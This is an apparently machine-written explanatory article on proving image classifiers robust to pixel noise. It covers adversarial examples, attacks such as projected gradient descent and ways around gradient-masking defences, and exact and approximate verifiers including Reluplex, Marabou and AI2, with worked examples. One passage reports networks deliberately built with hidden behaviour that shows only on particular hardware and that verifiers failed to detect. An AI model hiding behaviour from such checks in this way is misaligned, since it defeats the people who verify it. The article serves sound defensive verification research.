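# Certifying image classifiers against pixel noise, and why the proofs do not carry over to spatial transformations

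## What does it mean to prove that a classifier withstands pixel noise?

Research on robustness certification tries to prove, for a given neural network and image, that no small change to the image can alter the network's answer. It grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, which are programs that take in a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. In 2013 researchers reported that they could change the label by adding a pattern that people could hardly see. Many attempts to train this weakness away failed under closer testing. From 2017 on, several groups instead wrote programs that search for a mathematical proof that no pattern below a stated size changes the label.

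### From pixels to a class

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which compute in layers. Write z for the list of numbers that enters a layer. For the first layer z is the image itself, one number per pixel (three in colour), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The layer forms weighted sums of these numbers and adds constants, in matrix notation Wz + c, and then replaces every negative result with zero. The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

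ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

A deep network alternates these two steps, and Wong and Kolter (2018) write it in this form in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Training determines the weights W and the constants c, which are fixed numbers in any proof about the trained network.

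Only the max makes such a network hard to analyse. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a ReLU active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and the output is 0. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is one linear function. But two images that differ only slightly can put the same ReLU into different states. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative for some images under consideration and positive for others, and n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The exact question is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

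### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for a change that causes misclassification as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, the goal is to find the smallest change r for which the network gives x + r that label, while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately, with a standard numerical optimiser, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a picture that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. They named these pictures adversarial examples.

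Random noise of the same size does far less harm than chosen changes. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. Changes chosen to fool it, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and at 0.3 the error rate was 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, a person can barely read the digits, but a network still classified about half of them correctly.

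Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the harmful changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attribute the networks' vulnerability to their largely linear behaviour. This is plausible because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel changes by 0.1 in either direction. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.28. The worst case is 28 times the typical case, and the ratio grows with the number of pixels.

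The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used freely available models to compute changes of at most 8/255 per pixel to famous historical photographs. The changes caused commercial vision-language models to classify the photographs as fake at rates between 37.5% and 100%, depending on the model.

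### ℓp balls and local robustness

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small". The usual measures are three norms of the change r, whose entries r₁, …, rₙ are the changes to the individual pixel values:

- ℓ1: ‖r‖₁ = |r₁| + … + |rₙ|, the total change
- ℓ2: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length
- ℓ∞: ‖r‖∞ = the largest of |r₁|, …, |rₙ|

The ℓp ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ1 size of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in all three norms. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the first image but not the second, and the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 does the reverse. The ℓ∞ ball is also the easiest to represent in a program because it is a box, in which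 each pixel has its own interval from x − ε to x + ε, independent of the other pixels. In an image with 256 brightness levels, the common choice ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels.

A noise perturbation is a change to an image that is limited only by an ℓp norm, so the changed image can lie anywhere in an ℓp ball around the original. The literature calls these changes "noise-based", a term that *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) uses to distinguish them from shifts, rotations and bends of the picture, most of which fall outside the ball. The term is slightly misleading, since nothing here is random. A claim about noise perturbations covers every image in the ball, including the one that an opponent with full knowledge of the network would pick.

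Proving that a classifier withstands pixel noise means proving that it is locally robust. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives every image in the ball of radius ε around x the same class as x. Katz and colleagues stated this definition for the ℓ∞ ball in 2017, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos use essentially the same definition in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), with the correct label in place of the predicted one. "Local" means that the claim concerns one image, so it has to be proved separately for each image and may fail for some.

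A proof of local robustness is called a certificate. As Wong and Kolter point out, a certificate for an unlabelled image does not show that the prediction is right, because a network can give the same wrong label to every image in the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

The definition also does not specify which ε is reasonable. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, a uniform mid-grey picture lies in the ball around every image, so no classifier could be robust at both a 3 and a 7. Useful radii are far smaller, and people have to choose them by judging which changes should not matter.

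### Why surviving attacks is not proof

The obvious way to test a classifier is to attack it. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts at or near the image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the program moves the image back to the nearest point inside. If the search ends on a wrong label, it has found an adversarial example, which proves that the classifier is not robust around that image. A failed search doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball.

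One also cannot try every image. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, each value can take 17 levels (fewer near pure black or white), which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that sampling around an image rarely hits.

Several defences looked strong only because they disrupted the gradient, which attacks use to choose the direction of each step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradient, by design or by accident. Some put a non-differentiable operation in front of the network, some added randomness, and some chained so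 many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by working around the disruption, for instance by running the network normally in the forward direction and replacing the non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% for four of them when used on their own. Their attacks did not contradict the reported results for adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated during training.

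After that, researchers began to test their defences with attacks designed to break them, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried such attacks.

Even a respected standard test can overestimate how well a defence works. One recent defence gives each real class a "dummy" twin, trains the network to send adversarial examples to the twin, and then counts the twin as the real class. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, tries to push the true class's score below some other score. The twin's score is the easiest to raise, but an image assigned to the twin still counts as correctly classified. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that pushes both scores down. On CIFAR-10,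 a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the share of images that withstood attack at ε = 8/255 dropped from 58.61% to 29.52%. The lower figure counts the images that this one attack failed to break, so a better attack may lower it again.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. Wong and Kolter called the resulting cycle of attacks and defenses an "arms race" and wanted a guarantee that would hold against attacks nobody had yet invented.

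### The recipe

The methods that supply such guarantees differ a great deal inside, but they share an outline. First, describe the input set S, the set of images over which the claim is to hold; for noise perturbations this is an ℓp ball. Next, for each rival class i, look at the margin, the score of the correct class y minus the score of the rival:

mᵢ(x) = f_y(x) − fᵢ(x)

The network scores the correct class above class i exactly where mᵢ is positive. If the smallest value of mᵢ over S is positive for every rival class i, the network predicts the correct class for every image in S. With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems per image, one for each rival.

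Finding the exact minimum takes the most computation, and it is often unnecessary. A number L known to be no greater than the minimum is enough to finish the proof if L is positive, because the minimum must then be positive too. *TorchLean* (2026) carries out this argument in the proof-checking language Lean and describes it as an "infinite-to-finite" reduction, which replaces a statement about infinitely many images with a short list of inequalities between computed bounds.

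Most of the ingenuity goes into computing a good L. Ruoss and colleagues describe the usual method, which encloses the input set in a convex shape, pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary, and checks the final shape. The final shape contains every combination of scores that the network can produce from the input set, so if the margin is positive throughout the shape, it is positive for every image in the set. But the shape also contains combinations that no image in the set produces, and one of these can make L negative. Bounding the margin directly, rather than each score separately, helps because the image that gives the correct class its lowest score may not be the one that gives the rival its highest.

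Reluplex instead searches for an image in S that violates the property. If there is one, the program returns it. If the program can show that there is none, it has proved that the property holds for every image in S.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list its possible answers as true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, so an answer of "true" means the network is robust on S. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Szász and colleagues observe that an attack program that reported "robust" whenever it found no counterexample would never reject a robust image. But it would be unsound, because its search could miss a counterexample, as the broken defences above show.

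Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a robust network. Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound of L = −0.2 on the margin. The true minimum could be 0.3, which means the network is robust and the bound was too loose, or −0.1, which means an adversarial example exists. The verifier's output is the same in both cases, so its failure does not show whether the network is robust. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for changes to a limited number of pixels, therefore marks a case as "unknown" when the bound is at or below zero.

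When certified accuracy comes from an incomplete method, it is a lower bound on the true share of images at which the network is robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes explicit. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, and the gap between the two can be wide. A complete verifier with unlimited time would close the gap, but Kaulen and colleagues note that hard cases often remain unsolved with a reasonable amount of computation.

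Strictly speaking, even a sound certificate covers the mathematical model of the network, not the running program. The proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the order of the operations can also change the result. Szász and colleagues used such differences to deliberately build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software settings, and the verifiers they tested did not detect it.

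### A small network to work with

Real classifiers have far too many units to follow by hand. Ruoss and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two hidden units, small enough to calculate on paper. Its inputs are two pixel values with the ranges

x0 in [0, 0.25] and x1 in [0.25, 0.75].

The unperturbed image has x0 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. Ruoss and colleagues obtain the ranges by letting the pixels move, but the same box is also the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 around the unperturbed image, once one drops negative pixel values. It therefore serves equally well as an example of a noise perturbation. The inputs to the two hidden units are

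a = 2x0 − x1 + 0.25
b = x1 − x0 + 0.125

and the scores of the two classes are

y1 = −2·ReLU(a)
y2 = ReLU(b) − ReLU(a).

For the unperturbed image a = −0.25 and b = 0.625, so y1 = 0 and y2 = 0.625, and the network chooses class 2. The task is to prove that y2 exceeds y1 for every pair of pixel values in the box. There is only one rival, so there is only one margin:

y2 − y1 = ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(a) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

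Trying the four corners of the box, as a simple test might, gives the following values.

| x0 | x1 | a | b | y1 | y2 | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 | −0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The margin is positive at all four corners. This is no stronger evidence about the rest of the box than a failed attack, because a ReLU network's margin can be lowest away from the corners.

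The columns for a and b are more informative because both are linear in x0 and x1. A linear function on a box takes its smallest and largest values at corners, so a ranges over exactly [−0.5, 0.5] and b over [0.125, 0.875]. Since b is always positive, its ReLU is always active and can be replaced by b itself without any loss. The input a takes both signs, so its ReLU is the only unstable one. In the plane of the two pixel values, the line a = 0 runs from the corner (0, 0.25) to the corner (0.25, 0.75) and cuts the box into two triangles. The network is linear within each triangle. A person can settle an example this small by inspection, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works when there are thousands of units and no picture to inspect.

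## How does Reluplex decide the question exactly?

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, so its user supplies the network, the bounds on the inputs and the negation of the claim. To check a picture of a 3 against the rival class 8, for example, the query requires every pixel to lie within ε of its original value and the score for 8 to be at least as high as the score for 3. If some set of values meets all these conditions, Reluplex returns SAT, for satisfiable, and the pixel values in that set form an adversarial example. If none does, it returns UNSAT, which proves the claim for this rival.

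Everything in the query except the ReLUs is a linear equation or inequality. The simplex method has long been a good algorithm for solving these, and Katz and colleagues extended it to handle ReLUs. The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex".

### The simplex method

The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. It also keeps a list of equations, called the tableau, that each express one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are called basic, and the rest are called non-basic. In the version that Reluplex uses, all values start at 0. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm corrects these one at a time.

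An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables from the equations. It cannot change a basic variable directly, because that variable's equation determines its value. To correct a basic variable, the algorithm first performs a pivot, which swaps it with a non-basic variable from the same equation. If the equation is s = u + 2v, a pivot of s and u rewrites it as u = s − 2v and substitutes s − 2v for u in all the other equations. This makes s non-basic, so an update can change its value.

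A pivot only helps if the other variable has room to move in the right direction. Suppose s = u + 2v must be at least 4, and u and v have both reached their upper bounds of 1. Then s cannot exceed 3, so the conditions contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT. If every variable gets within its bounds, the answer is SAT. With a suitable rule for choosing which variables to swap, the method always reaches one of these answers in finitely many steps.

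### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

A ReLU is not linear, so the tableau cannot represent it. Solving a separate linear problem for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would avoid this difficulty, but Katz and colleagues found it practical only for very small networks.

Reluplex postpones deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input (superscript b, for "backward-facing") and one for its output (superscript f, for "forward-facing"). The tableau connects the input variable to the previous layer and the output variable to the next one, but no equation connects the two to each other. Reluplex lists these pairs separately, and during the search a pair may violate the rule that the output equals max(0, input), just as a variable may be out of bounds. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a pair that violates the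 rule and changes one of the two values to repair it, pivoting first if necessary. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex then corrects those.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden units p and q, and one output y. Unit p receives x, unit q receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. For inputs between 0 and 1 the output equals the input. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1, which is plainly possible, so the interest is in how the algorithm gets there. Three helper variables, whose bounds force them to be 0, turn the network's connections into a tableau:

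s1 = pᵇ − x
s2 = qᵇ + x
s3 = y − pᶠ − qᶠ

| Step | x | pᵇ | pᶠ | qᵇ | qᶠ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot s3 with pᶠ, set s3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p: input 0, output 0.5 |
| Update pᵇ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s1 = 0.5 |
| Pivot s1 with x, set s1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s2 = 0.5 |
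| Pivot s2 with qᵇ, set s2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The last row is a solution, in which the input 0.5 gives the output 0.5. Reluplex repaired one ReLU pair and did not have to handle the active and inactive cases separately.

### When repairs are not enough

Repairs can go on forever, since fixing one pair may break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem into two copies when the count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The ReLU's input must be at least 0 in one copy and at most 0 in the other, so the ReLU is linear in each. The query is UNSAT only if both copies are. In the worst case Reluplex splits on every ReLU, which leaves a finite number of ordinary simplex problems, so the method is complete.

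Reluplex uses two additional techniques to reduce the number of splits. The first, bound tightening, calculates new bounds from existing ones. For example, if u and v are both at least 0.1, the equation s = u + 2v implies that s is at least 0.3. If such a calculation raises the lower bound of a ReLU's input above 0, that ReLU must be active and Reluplex need not split on it. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others. The second, conflict analysis, traces a contradiction back to the split that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth together, without trying their alternatives.

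### The small network, case by case

The two-pixel network above has only one unstable ReLU, so two cases are enough to find its exact worst margin. The ReLU with input b is always active. The margin, m for short, is therefore

m = ReLU(a) + b.

It also helps to add up the definitions of a and b, because x1 cancels:

a + b = (2x0 − x1 + 0.25) + (x1 − x0 + 0.125) = x0 + 0.375

In the inactive case, a ≤ 0 and m = b. Using the sum to substitute for b gives m = x0 + 0.375 − a. Since x0 is at least 0 and a is at most 0, m is at least 0.375, and it equals 0.375 at the corner x0 = 0, x1 = 0.25.

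In the active case, a ≥ 0 and m = a + b = x0 + 0.375. The minimum is again 0.375, at the same corner.

Each case is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear function under linear conditions. The smallest margin over the box is exactly 0.375, so the network chooses class 2 for every image in it. This minimum equals the smallest of the four corner values in the earlier table.

Proving that a margin is positive can be much easier than finding its minimum. Reluplex could answer the robustness query here without examining either case. The query adds the condition m ≤ 0. Since b is at least 0.125 and a ReLU's output is never negative, bound tightening gives m ≥ 0.125, which contradicts that condition.

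### Why the problem is NP-complete

Larger networks rarely collapse like this, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. They did so by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is true if at least one of its three literals (variables or negated variables) is. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this example:

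(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, which is linear. A clause with the literals q1, q2 and q3 needs one ReLU:

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

This equals 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network's output is the sum of these values over all clauses, so in the example it reaches 3 exactly when the formula is true, for instance with X1 = X2 = 1. A program that could quickly tell whether the output of any such network can reach the number of clauses could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

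The translation has to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, because a network accepts everything in between. If every input is ½, the three literals of every clause add up to 1.5 and the network counts every formula as true. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each variable and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this excludes nothing: at x = ½ and a small ε the result is 0, which the condition allows. They replaced it with

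ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½,

which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer must have evidence that is short and quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as this evidence, but did not show that it can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

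A method that handles every network in polynomial time therefore exists only if P = NP, which is an open question. The theorem does not prove that the running time must be exponential, and it applies to the hardest networks, not typical ones. The list of ReLU states also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

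The construction has since been used to test verifiers for bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks built from similar gadgets. Half of them encode satisfiable formulas and half unsatisfiable ones, so the right answers are known in advance.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

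Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft software, not on images. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs score the possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the network recommends the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but this cannot rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

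The researchers formulated ten properties and searched for violations. The depth in the following table is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in each row.

| Property | Result | Total hours | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved | 0.1 | 55 | 88,388 |
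| | 35 violated | 22.9 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 proved | 7.8 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 proved | 3.5 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 50.1 | 50 | 548,496 |
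| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 violated | 11.1 | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder, narrower conditions: "clear" | 1 proved | 5.5 | 49 | 88,520 |

With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Where it finished, Reluplex needed at most about half a million splits per network, so tightening and repairs eliminated almost all of the combinations. Among the violations it found, those of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

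They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose programs. Four were SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it can be true, and the fifth was Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Each program had four hours for each of eight simple queries. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three, each within about a second. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. But all eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measured how fast the programs find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists.

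Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness under the ℓ∞ definition at five arbitrary input points for one of the networks, using radii of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At three points, Reluplex proved robustness for all five radii. At the other two, it proved robustness for 0.01 and 0.025 and found counterexamples for the three larger radii. The time grew steeply with the radius. At one of the robust points, the proof took 6 seconds for 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and more than four hours for 0.1.

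These balls have five dimensions, one for each sensor reading, whereas the ball around an MNIST digit has 784. The study therefore showed that exact proofs were possible for real networks with a few hundred ReLUs, but not whether they were possible for image classifiers. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which they checked by comparing two copies of a network on any two nearby inputs. This check was much harder because the second copy doubled the number of ReLUs and the inputs were no longer restricted to a small region, so they could complete it only for small networks.

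The word "proved" in the table also needs a qualification. The algorithm is sound with exact real numbers, but the program that produced the results used floating-point numbers. A large query can take millions of pivots, and exact fractions would have made the program at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most experiments needed no more than two such repairs. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness".

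### Switches instead of repairs

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake took a different exact route in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. To encode a ReLU with input t and output r, one first needs bounds l < 0 < u on t. A switch d, which is either 0 or 1, then records the ReLU's state:

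r ≥ 0
r ≥ t
r ≤ u·d
r ≤ t − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the second and fourth lines force r = t, the active state. If d = 0, the first and third lines force r = 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0, the inactive state. One such group of constraints for each unstable ReLU, together with the linear parts of the network, describes the network exactly. The solver can minimise the margin, so it can return the worst case as well as a yes or no.

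A typical solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program and a lower bound on the margin. It fixes switches at 0 and 1 only where this bound is too weak. The quality of the bound depends on l and u. In the small network, a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. At a = 0 the true output of the ReLU is 0, but with d = ½ the inequalities allow any output up to 0.25. Replacing −l and u with 1,000 raises this limit to 500 and makes the first lower bound almost worthless. Katz and colleagues used "a very large positive constant" in their encoding for Gurobi, so their comparison may have made this approach look weaker than it is.

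The encoding is still in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, applies it to smaller networks after computing tight values for l and u.

### Marabou and other descendants

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the original repair loop. DeepSoI adds up how badly all the ReLU pairs disagree and searches for an assignment that reduces this total to zero. It also uses the total to choose the next split, preferring the ReLU with the largest effect on it. Marabou now also calculates linear bounds through the whole network at every stage of the search, using a technique from the CROWN family. In the 2023 competition it came second overall and first among the verifiers that run without a graphics processor.

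Marabou can also produce evidence for an UNSAT answer, which addresses part of the rounding problem. A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. For UNSAT, Marabou records a tree of all its splits. At the end of each branch, it stores multipliers that combine the equations into one that the bounds contradict. In the inactive case above, for example, adding the equations for a and b gave m = x0 + 0.375 − a, which cannot be 0 or less if x0 ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0. A separate, much simpler program can check such sums without repeating the search.

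The size of the trees depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces a way to remove unnecessary steps, which made Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

Other recent methods are designed to avoid repeating reasoning. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of ReLU states that Marabou has already ruled out and reuses them in related queries. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, gather such facts before and during the search by provisionally making each unstable ReLU active, then inactive, and recording which other ReLUs this forces into one state. Marabou and α,β-CROWN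 proved up to 34% more instances unsatisfiable with this technique added.

At the 2026 competition, three of the thirteen verifiers solved all 186 instances from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the queries on which Reluplex had timed out. Marabou did not enter. The top tools combine case splits with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors, and newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement over Reluplex.

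Reluplex is awkward to apply to image classifiers. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST. Its first layers slide small filters over the image to produce a list of features, and its last layers are fully connected, like those of the aircraft networks. They ran Reluplex only on the fully connected layers, starting from the features of a handwritten 6. When each feature could change by up to 0.2, the network could output only 6. At 0.3 it could also output 5, and at 0.5 it could output 8 as well. To obtain an adversarial image, they then worked backwards from the changed features through the first layers, and discarded the attempt if no image matched those features.

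A positive result from this method certifies a box of features, not an ℓ∞ ball of images. Small changes to many pixels might move the features out of the box, so a guarantee about pixels would also require bounding the features that the first layers can produce from any image in the ball.

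## How does AI2 follow a whole set of images through a network?

AI2 provides the kind of bound that was missing from the Conv-Reluplex experiment. As described above, it passes a shape containing the whole input set through the network layer by layer, then checks the margin on the final shape. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presented the program as the first sound verifier to handle convolutional networks.

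AI2 stands for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence". Abstract interpretation is a theory for proving facts about every possible run of a program without running it. Cousot (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation*, dates it to the 1970s, when it was used to prove program analysers correct. A neural network is also a program, and although having no loops makes it easier to analyse, its size makes the analysis difficult.

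### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

AI2 needs a family of shapes and a rule for each type of layer. The rule takes a shape S and returns a shape S′ from the same family. It is sound if S′ contains the layer's output for every point in S. S′ usually contains other points too, because the exact set of outputs rarely belongs to the family. If every rule is sound, applying them layer by layer to a shape that contains all the input images gives a final shape that contains the network's output for each of those images.

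Gehr and colleagues compare three families of shapes on an example with four points (p, q):

(0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2)

A linear layer turns each point into (r, q), where r = 2p − q. The claim to prove is that r is never below −2, which is true here because the four values of r are −1, 1, −1 and 2. Four points are easy to check one by one, but the calculation with shapes works the same way for infinitely many points.

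A box gives each coordinate its own interval. The smallest box around the four points has p between 0 and 2 and q between 1 and 3. It contains the point (0, 3), where r = −3, so the proof fails. None of the four points has both p = 0 and q = 3, but any box that contains all four must include that combination.

A polyhedron is a region with flat sides, which a list of linear inequalities describes. The smallest convex one around the points is

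q ≤ 2p + 1, q ≤ 4 − p, q ≥ 1, q ≥ p.

The first inequality says directly that 2p − q is at least −1, which is the exact minimum.

A zonotope is more flexible than a box and less flexible than a general polyhedron. It expresses each coordinate as a constant plus multiples of free variables, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The literature calls these variables noise symbols or generators, although nothing about them is random. One zonotope that contains the four points is

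p = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2
q = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3.

Because e1 appears in both lines, raising it increases p and q together. Substituting both lines into r = 2p − q gives

r = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3.

The largest and smallest values of such an expression are its constant plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here the constant is 0 and the sum is 2, so r lies between −2 and 2 and the proof just succeeds.

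| Shape | Whole-number points inside | Lowest r | Proves r ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 | no |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 | yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 | yes |

The more precise shapes take more computation. A box needs only two numbers per coordinate, but finding the range of even one coordinate of a polyhedron means solving a linear program (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). With polyhedra, AI2 took several days on the smallest networks that Gehr and colleagues tested. DeepPoly, a later method, avoids much of this computation by limiting the number of inequalities.

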